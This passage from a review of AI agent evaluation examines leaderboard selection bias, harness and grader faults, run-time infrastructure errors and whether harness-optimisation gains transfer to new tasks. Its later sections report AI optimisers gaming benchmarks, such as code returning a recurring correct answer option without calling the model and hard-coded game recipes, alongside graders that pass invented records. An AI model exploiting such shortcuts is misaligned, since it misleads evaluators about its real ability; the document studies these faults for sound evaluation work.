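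It is harder to say how much this adds to a score. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 versions in the detailed account. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier simulation. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores in the original chart were drawn from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. The detailed account describes simulated contests scored with the Bradley–Terry model, so 50 is the better figure to use. Part of this gain is real, because the simulated versions differ in true skill and the highest scorer will often be a better model.

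Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard without telling the operator that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena answers that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company can still use that noise to raise its published score by choosing the best of several results. With margins of that size, submitting two identical copies and keeping the better score adds about six points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and some of that difference may be real.

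In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation used for the 50 agents gives a similar figure of about 14 points, which is 2.25 times the standard error of about 6.3 points for a score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. So LMArena seems to be right that luck alone adds far less than 100 points. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 51.6% of the time, but 11 points could still move it up several places where scores are close together.

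LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, says that Singh and colleagues confuse the legitimate gain from choosing a better model with selection bias. LMArena adds that new votes after a model's release dilute the lucky early ones. If 2,000 new votes join the original 3,000 and all count equally, an inflation of 11 points falls to about seven. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

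This second argument is a good defence of Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't apply to a fixed agent benchmark. An agent that got lucky on 89 tasks keeps its score until someone runs it again. A rerun on the same tasks removes only part of the luck, because the chosen version may happen to suit those particular tasks and would still suit them the second time.

Fresh votes also don't help if a company has fitted its model to the tastes of the people who vote. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, and that a gain there is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues report that results on the two correlate at 98.6%, but a correlation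 across models that weren't tuned on Arena data may not hold for one that was. The experiment shows that the data help on Arena-type questions, but how much they would raise a leaderboard score is uncertain.

The two sides also disagree about access to testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. In an earlier response, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found that response disappointing because it doesn't address companies' ability to choose which model to release. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere and disclose that it has models on the leaderboard, while LMArena is defending its own product.

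### How far the argument applies to agents

The bioinformatics figures are evidence against both fully trusting and fully dismissing developers' claims. New methods won 64% of the neutral comparisons, when they would have won about half if they were no better than old ones. Developers were usually right that their new method was better, but they were too confident about it.

Those figures cannot be used to correct agent scores. Buchka and colleagues counted wins, so their result does not show whether an agent with a reported score of 70% really succeeds 65% or 50% of the time. The circumstances also differ. Researchers who propose a method usually run the rival methods themselves and may run them badly, whereas on many agent leaderboards each developer submits its own agent, so an expert runs every entry. Boulesteix and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that this arrangement makes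 it impossible to separate the quality of the method from the skill of the person running it. For agents, that skill includes how many versions the team could afford to try.

A public benchmark removes some of the freedom that researchers have when they publish new methods. Everyone uses the same tasks and grader, so a developer cannot switch to a more convenient data set partway through, but can still choose which benchmarks to mention. However, software may now complete overnight a search that once took a team of researchers months. Fixed benchmarks should reduce the bias and faster searches should increase it, but we cannot tell from the bioinformatics evidence which effect is larger.

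The arithmetic is more useful for judging a particular claim. If a developer picked the best of 50 prompts on 89 tasks and reports a gain of five points, luck could easily account for all of it. A gain of 30 points is too large to be luck if the prompts were fixed in advance, but a developer who read the failures and wrote fixes for them one at a time could overfit by that much. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the developer tried and whether earlier results shaped later ones. Developers can also remove the luck of selection themselves by testing the chosen version once on held-out tasks. With 100 such tasks, the final score would still have a standard error of about five points, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high.

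## The view that shared test infrastructure distorts scores

A final test on held-out tasks removes the advantage an agent gets from lucky scores during selection, but the same software usually runs both the old and new tasks. Suppose a grader fails any attempt in which the agent ends a conversation without a particular closing command. An agent that leaves out the command will fail both old and new tasks, however well it does the work. People who hold this third view think such faults are common and sometimes large enough to change which agent looks best.

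Testing on held-out tasks does not change the harness *c* or the grader *j* in Zhang and colleagues' formula *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*). The machine and its limits usually stay the same too, so the score still reflects the whole combination, not just the model.

### A harness that does the model's work

In the extreme case, the choice of model makes no difference to the score. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi, two leading models from different companies, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

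The tie occurred because the harness's fixed code retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Separately, the grader checked the format of a submission and the agent's own description of it but never compared the records with the correct ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

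To separate the two faults, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on one task under two harnesses and graded every attempt with two graders. The new harness left all the decisions to the model, and the new grader compared the submitted records with the true ones.

| | Original grader | Grader that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0.987 for all seven models | 1.000 for all seven models |
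| Harness that leaves decisions to the model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Under the original harness, the seven models submitted byte-identical files, so no grader could have distinguished them. Under the new one, the original grader still gave 0.523 to Llama-3.3-70B, whose records were all wrong. The new harness also requires the model to write out the whole set of records itself, so the lowest scores partly measure whether a model can copy out a long file. Llama could fetch about 83% of the records when a harness did the writing, but submitted an empty file when it had to write them too.

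ComtradeBench shows that this failure can happen but doesn't establish that it is common. Zhang and colleagues also examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Its grader correctly rejected wrong answers in the right format. Switching among τ-bench's four harnesses moved one model's score by up to 27 points. But each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the 27-point difference amounts to four tasks and was not statistically significant.

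Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score measures a model's ability only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark claims to test. If the harness makes those decisions, the developer can either let the model make them instead or report the score as the whole system's.

### Graders and reporting rules

Changing the grading rule can reverse a ranking even when the agents' runs stay the same. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored saved records of finished runs under several public rules. For τ-bench, one rule compares the final state of the database with the expected state, while others compare the agent's actions with a reference list. An agent that makes the right booking by an unexpected route could pass the first kind of rule and fail the second. The choice of rule moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Run-to-run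 variation cannot explain these differences, because every rule was applied to the same runs.

The largest change was 20.9 points, on MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The same submissions had a success rate of 34.2% when success meant beating the median and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. This is less worrying than the τ-bench result, because the two rules plainly measure different levels of performance. Readers would be misled only if the score were reported without the rule used.

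Scores also depend on how missing answers are counted. Two agents built on the same GPT-4o model were tested on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. One submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and the other submitted none for 4. The gap between the two agents is 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure and 13.3 points if it is excluded. Masters and colleagues looked at 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score.

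### Faults while a test is running

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards using only their published records and found four errors. The leaderboards were HAL, introduced by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and the one for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

The first error was in HAL's cost figures. When one piece of software passed a model call on to another, both logged it, and HAL added the two entries. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The doubling depended on the harness and the model's provider, so cost comparisons across harnesses and providers were unfair.

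The second error affected success rates. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two harnesses, one written for τ-bench (Tool-Calling) and one meant for many benchmarks (Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist's success rate was 13 points lower. But τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, which happens when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent uses certain tools. Generalist often sent a last message and stopped without triggering either, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the remaining attempts under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

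Most of that rise comes from tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. τ-bench passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves it unchanged, even if the agent understood nothing. On tasks that required a change, Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The corrected figure is therefore a poor measure of ability, but it allows a fairer comparison with Tool-Calling, which had already benefited from the same lenient rule.

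The third error was in the records of what agents did. The τ-bench grader works out the correct end state by carrying out a reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment added those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. The error didn't change any scores, but it could mislead anyone who studies the records or trains a model on them.

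The fourth error appeared when Liu used τ²-bench's own command to grade old runs with newer code. The command recognised one type of run by the agent's name, and four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the software printed warnings but rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools and still produced scores, which fell by 59 to 82 points. Correct updates can also change rankings, as when an announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

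HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added notes, but did not change the published numbers. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because other leaderboards combine software in the same ways. This is a reasonable inference, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common the errors are. Liu accepts that leaderboards are still useful as rough guides, since none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger.

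The software that comes with a benchmark sometimes reveals test answers. One of τ-bench's official agents is a "few-shot" agent, which shows the model worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for evaluations with this agent when they found, through an automated reading of their logs, that the examples included test tasks. They withdrew the results. The leak did not clearly help every model. In Liu's figures for the same 41 tasks, five of nine models scored higher with the few-shot agent than with the Tool-Calling agent, and four scored lower. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the few-shot agent and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 22% and 38%. The two agents also differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the leak.

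### Memory, operating systems and file names

Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of machine resource limits, keeping the harness and tasks the same. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With no limits, these errors ended 0.5% of attempts, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

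Those six points have two causes. As resources increased to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost four because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, which takes more memory than a small container has. Others write the mathematics directly, which takes much less, so the memory limit affects which approach succeeds.

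The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups match. It found an effect in the same direction for several Claude models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It reports no case in which changing the limits reversed the order of two models.

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes less obvious influences. When a prompt did not specify a programming language, one model chose Python on Linux and .NET on Windows. In a test of which cloud provider agents prefer, the account name "azureuser" put the name of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway. Microsoft also observed agents leaving out login checks when a folder name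 such as "poc" (proof of concept) suggested throwaway work. Microsoft gives no scores for these effects, so the examples are useful as warnings but don't show how large the effects are.

Harness developers can introduce such faults too. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that several harnesses started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment. The agents hit import errors in many attempts and kept retrying, which used tokens without helping to solve the task.

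### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist based on faults of this kind, with two central conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates that the agent solved the task.

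τ-bench fails on task validity. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. An agent that returns nothing also passes them. It scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. An example of poor outcome validity comes from KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips. Its automatically generated test inputs were too narrow, and it overestimated how often agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points.

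For task validity, the checklist asks developers to state the version of every tool, clear data from earlier attempts, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. An automatic solver can then show that each task is possible. For outcome validity, developers should have people check the test cases, measure how much of the code the tests exercise and show that any language model used as a grader agrees with human judges. A third part covers how to report results.

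Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. The worst was SWE-Lancer, on which an agent could score 100% without solving a task, a result that belongs in the same category as deliberate attacks on graders. Audits of coding benchmarks have found similar problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, its overestimate of agents' performance fell by 33 percentage points. But the checklist mainly covers benchmark design, so, as Liu points out, a benchmark could pass it even if its leaderboard contained all four run-time errors.

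### Noise that averages out and bias that stays

Agents' scores also vary for no systematic reason. If an agent's true success rate is *a*, the infrastructure bias is *b* and the noise in one run has standard deviation *σ*, the average score over *R* runs has

mean *a* + *b* and standard deviation *σ* / √*R*

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in a score but not the bias. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the noise with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If the standard deviation of single runs is 1.5 points, the standard deviation of a nine-run average is 0.5, but a three-point bias is unchanged. These results are good evidence against trusting small gains from single runs, but they do not measure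 bias.

Noise can easily be mistaken for an effect of the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models under three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching model changed 26%. In one comparison on a larger set of tasks, two harnesses scored within 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. The second difference was statistically significant on its own and would have looked like a real finding.

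Some of the harness effects in this study were probably real. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored eight to nine points below the other two. A likely cause is that OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points on the hard tasks. A fault like this can favour one model over another without consistently favouring one harness.

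A stronger claim is that test infrastructure favours agents developed on it. The clearest case is HAL's grading error, which lowered Generalist's score by many points but hardly changed the score of the harness written for τ-bench. Training can have a similar effect. *DCAS* (2026) found that every base model's scores varied less across harnesses than those of any model trained further on recorded agent runs, so the training itself seems to have made the models dependent on particular harnesses. According to Liu and Han, models trained on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points under another.

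Evidence from commercial models is mixed. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) compared Codex, OpenAI's harness, with three harnesses from other developers on 16 machine-learning tasks. All four OpenAI models scored highest in Codex, by 6.3 to 68.8 points. But the smallest gap is a single task, each combination had only one run per task, and Codex may simply be the better harness for this work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that, across three other benchmarks, models did not consistently score highest in their own developers' harnesses. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 had at most a small advantage in Anthropic's harness, about two points and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek tested its model in eight harnesses because it worried about overfitting to one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports scores from 65.5% to 74.2% on a coding benchmark and concludes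 that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* shows only noise, and most of the differences Liu and Han measured are no larger than noise. The τ-bench comparison by Zhang and colleagues is too small to distinguish noise from a systematic effect. Both Anthropic and Masters and colleagues show systematic effects, but neither shows that these effects favour agents developed on the same infrastructure.

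More tasks cannot remove an effect that depends on the pairing of model and harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put a ceiling on how reliably a benchmark can rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *σ*²(M) be the variance due to lasting differences between models, *σ*²(MA) the variance due to particular pairings of model and harness, and *n* the number of harnesses tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability is

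*σ*²(M) / ( *σ*²(M) + *σ*²(MA) / *n* )

If the two variances are equal, the reliability of a leaderboard cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness but can reach 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the limited range of harnesses in HAL's data, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete agents, each with its own fixed harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above. A buyer who plans to use an agent exactly as tested can therefore rely on the rankings more than a reader who wants to know which model is better.

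### The case for shared infrastructure

Supporters of shared infrastructure reply that having every team build its own test set-up is worse, because differences between the set-ups get mixed up with differences between the agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents separately takes up to *m* × *n* pieces of software, while a shared layer needs only *m* + *n*. For 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, that is 102 instead of up to 1,760. They also ran the same agents on the original and adapted versions of benchmarks to check that the scores matched. If a shared fault lowers every agent's score equally, the ranking does not change.

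Shi and colleagues then ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the range of scores across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. This suggests that harness effects rarely hide large differences in ability. But the models ranged from small, cheap ones to the best available in early 2026, and each ran under only two harnesses. The ratio would be smaller for a few closely matched models, which are the ones leaderboard readers most need help comparing.

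Faults in a shared layer also affect everyone who uses it. In Shi and colleagues' system, the software that connected the GAIA2 benchmark never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for. On all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did.

In its comparisons, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) mostly quotes rival developers' published scores, because running their models on Laguna's own set-up might bias the results. This avoids putting those models at a disadvantage, but the compared scores then come from different machines and harnesses.

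### Logs, fixed environments, crossed tests and second graders

Published logs let outsiders find these faults. Masters and colleagues propose publishing every score with a record of each attempt, the grading rule and a list of anything left out. Liu suggests an easier first step: reporting the share of attempts that reached the grader. A reader who saw "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have questioned Generalist's score at once. Each logged action should also have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* used logs to look for faults that make scores too low, and found that some of τ-bench's reference answers may conflict with the airline policy the agent must follow. But logs help only if somebody examines them. HAL had published its records, and the errors came to light because an outsider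 recalculated the results.

For fixed environments, Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system shuts the task down. The two levels should be close enough that scores at each differ only by chance. Microsoft recommends using neutral folder names and listing the operating system and software versions with every result. These steps make a score easier to reproduce but don't remove bias, because every run in a fixed Linux container will favour agents that work well in Linux.

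Crossed tests, which run every model under every harness, can reveal bias of this kind. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 tasks. For each pairing it calculated

pairing effect = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

A result of zero means the model did as well under that harness as the two averages predict. Kimi-K3 scored about seven points below that prediction under Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The design is expensive because testing 70 pairings on 274 tasks takes 19,180 attempts, even without repeat runs. Smaller versions cost less but can easily miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference between harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time.

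A second grader can catch the first grader's errors. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. A separate evaluation agent calculates each score on held-out data, using a standard program rather than the tested agent's code, and another agent reads the record of each attempt for signs of cheating. A second grader helps most when it uses a different method from the first, such as checking the finished booking instead of the list of actions. It must also receive every attempt. If HAL had sent a second grader only the conversations that the first had graded, the second would have missed the half of Generalist's attempts that were left ungraded.

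## How much of an optimised agent's gain carries over to new tasks?

Software that rewrites an agent's harness to raise its score is the clearest case of a design driven by a metric. The software receives the scores, usually with the full record of every failed attempt, so the information behind the design is known. During 2026, several groups tested the resulting agents on tasks that had not been used to tune them. Some did worse on these tasks than before tuning, some did no better, and others kept much of their gain.

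### How software tunes a harness

The process needs two models. One does the benchmark tasks, and its weights stay fixed. The other, the optimiser, usually runs inside a coding agent such as Claude Code and rewrites the first model's harness. A typical system works like this:

1. The agent attempts every task in the search set, and the system saves its scores and traces (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and what each command returned).
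2. The optimiser reads these files, along with the code and results of earlier versions.
3. It writes one or more new versions of the harness.
4. The agent attempts the search tasks again under each new version, and the system saves those results too.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest search score.

Choosing the best of many versions inflates the winner's score through luck, and reading the failures between versions lets the optimiser fit individual tasks.

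*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) shows one such search edit by edit. The optimiser, Claude Opus 5, started from a simple agent of about 130 lines that answers questions about a collection of business documents. It first made the agent research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. It then repaired malformed tool calls, added reference notes about the tables in these particular documents, and made the agent's final answers more robust. Its last three edits mostly raised the number of parallel attempts, from three to four, five and then six.

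These edits differ in how useful they would be on other tasks. Repairing tool calls should help on almost any task, while the crib sheet helps only with these documents. Extra attempts may help anywhere, but they cost more on every question, and a developer could have added them without any search.

### Giving the untuned agent the same budget

Wang and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that earlier work had not compared optimised harnesses with an untuned agent given the same number of attempts. They made that comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models and five attempts per task. In parallel sampling, the untuned agent makes five independent attempts and submits one. In sequential refinement, each attempt after the first starts from a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution uses the attempts for five rounds of rewriting a single harness for all the tasks,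 and harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

Wang and colleagues used a published system called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) for harness evolution. AHE normally also searches for harnesses that other people have already tuned for the benchmark. The researchers turned this search off because it would have mixed borrowed solutions with discovered ones. All methods started with a harness that gave the model only a command line.

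| Method | No tests available | Tests available | Tests available, any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Parallel sampling scored 82.0% and evolved harnesses scored 69.7%, but the two figures measure different things. Parallel sampling used the benchmark's own tests to pick a passing attempt, so its 82.0% is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five tries. By the same rule, harness evolution reached 79.0%, which narrows the gap from twelve points to three.

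The first column is more relevant to ordinary use, because a user with a new problem rarely has a finished set of tests for it. In that column the model had to choose among its own five answers, and parallel sampling still scored about five points higher than harness evolution. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%, apparently because the model judged its own work poorly and revised the harness on bad evidence.

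To test for transfer, Wang and colleagues then tuned on their 45 search tasks, with tests available, and ran the chosen harness on the 34 held-out tasks. The average over the three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

They read this as severe overfitting, but the figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Even on the tasks used for tuning, harness evolution raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. That is smaller than the 2.5-point difference between two of their experiments for the same untuned agent with GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 59.4% in one and 56.9% in the other. The held-out averages also rest on only about 200 attempts each, too few to exclude a true gain of several points. A safer conclusion is that five rounds of this system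 did little for Terminal-Bench agents, either on the tasks used for tuning or on new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a command line and a basic prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

They found large gains on long games, where the agent has to work out unfamiliar rules as it plays. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and scores agents on completion and on efficiency compared with people. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, rewriting the harness during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% for each. When only the agent's memory could change, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9, so the skills and tools that the agents wrote for themselves, such as one that compared successive frames of the game, accounted for much of the gain. On five games and simulators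 from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the relative gains were 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

The comparison starts from well-engineered harnesses, so it is good evidence that rewriting a harness can do more than repair a weak starting point. But the agents adapted to each game separately, and Wang and colleagues scored them on that same game. Those scores are useful if the agent will be used on the game it adapted to, but they don't show that a harness tuned on some games would help with others.

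### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a method for finding out where a gain came from. Let *S* be the average score on the search set, *H*₀ the starting harness and *Ĥ* the optimised one. They build two more versions for comparison. The first is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the optimised one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The second is the optimised harness with every detected shortcut disabled and everything else left alone. The gain then splits into

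*T* = *S*(*H*₀ with extra computation) − *S*(*H*₀)

*O* = *S*(*Ĥ*) − *S*(*Ĥ* without shortcuts)

*G* = *S*(*Ĥ* without shortcuts) − *S*(*H*₀ with extra computation)

*T* is the part of the gain that extra computation alone would have produced, *O* is the part due to overfitting, and *G* is the rest. They add up to the total gain, *S*(*Ĥ*) − *S*(*H*₀), because the middle terms cancel. An AI agent proposes how to match the computation and which shortcuts to disable, and a person checks both decisions.

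In one of their results, for a small Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, the optimised harness solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the starting harness, a gain of 27.1 points. It contained a rule that warned the agent whenever its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because the successful patches in the search set had been short. Disabling that rule removed 23% of the gain, or three tasks. The optimised harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and giving the starting harness similar computation reproduced another three tasks of the gain. The other seven came from changes such as telling the agent when an edit had failed to alter a file, which would help any programmer.

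Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimisation system. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain on the search set, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. That leaves at most 32% as general improvement. The averages by benchmark, calculated from their individual results, are far apart:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
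|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 combinations come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, so those two benchmarks dominate the 54%. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would explain about 44% and extra computation 22%. Neither average can be applied to another agent's score, because a benchmark with an easily exploited pattern will produce a lot of overfitting, and one that rewards long lists of answers will reward extra computation.

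The regularity in LiveMath is an answer option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. All three optimisation systems found the pattern. Meta-Harness, the system of Lee and colleagues, wrote code that looks for this statement and returns the option without calling the model. SkillOpt, which edits only a document of advice for the agent, made the option the default answer, and AHE added an instruction to the prompt.

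The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and was again always correct. A harness that Meta-Harness had tuned for a very small Qwen model got all 53 right, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall held-out score of 75 out of 124 (60%) therefore overstates the agent's ability at research-level mathematics. On questions without that option, it can be expected to score about half that.

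ALFWorld is harder to judge. For the same small model, Meta-Harness expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the search set. The new harness never calls the model. It contains a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, and fixed recipes such as taking an object to the microwave to heat it. It also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, which included a room and several types of task missing from the search set. Ding and colleagues suggest that the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote prior knowledge of this well-known benchmark into the code.

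They class all of this gain as overfitting because it depends on how the benchmark's creators built the games. But most of it carried over to new games, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. A program that wins with no model to pay for would be very useful to someone who only needed to play ALFWorld, but it would provide almost no evidence about a household robot. Part of the 54% is therefore a real gain on the benchmark but poor evidence about anything else.

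The method can also miss overfitting, so Ding and colleagues treat *O* as a lower bound and *G* as an upper bound. Two harnesses for larger Qwen models gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the SWE-bench search set, and the analysis found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation in either. Both did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks. The cause could be luck in choosing the best of many versions, which the method would miss because a lucky version contains no suspicious line of code to disable. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 combinations, less than half as large in 8 and negative in 4.

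### What a validation set fixes

Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the final harness by its validation score, in 16 combinations with Meta-Harness. The optimiser received each version's total validation score but no individual results. They then used the held-out tasks to compare the version with the best validation score and the version with the best search score.

Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out result by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It raised the result in 10 of the 16 combinations and lowered it in 6. A validation set can reveal that a version was lucky on the search tasks or fitted too closely to a few of them, but it can't reveal the LiveMath shortcut, because the same answer option is in the validation questions and earns points there too.

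*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. Its system tries each edit on a small batch of search tasks, checks improvements on a validation set and records what each edit fixed or broke. On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, it reached 62.0% on the test tasks, compared with 53.0% for the starting harness. Without the validation check and the records, it scored 50.6%, worse than the starting harness. In that version, the optimiser added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it for every ordinary message. The agent then failed 22% of the validation tasks that the starting harness had solved, up from 8%. The full system made a similar mistake early on but rejected the edit.

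The validation score used to select a harness is still too high to report as its performance on new tasks. AutoSaddler's best harness scored 72.3% on the validation tasks and 62.0% on the test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues ran 180 searches with five models as optimisers, and 162 of them produced a validation score. In 115 of those 162 (71%), the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. Without bias, we would expect this in about half of them. Ursekar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to overfitting alone, because the test tasks may have been harder. They used one fixed split for each of four benchmarks, so a single hard test set would lower the test scores of dozens of searches.

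### Repeated tuning and memorised answers

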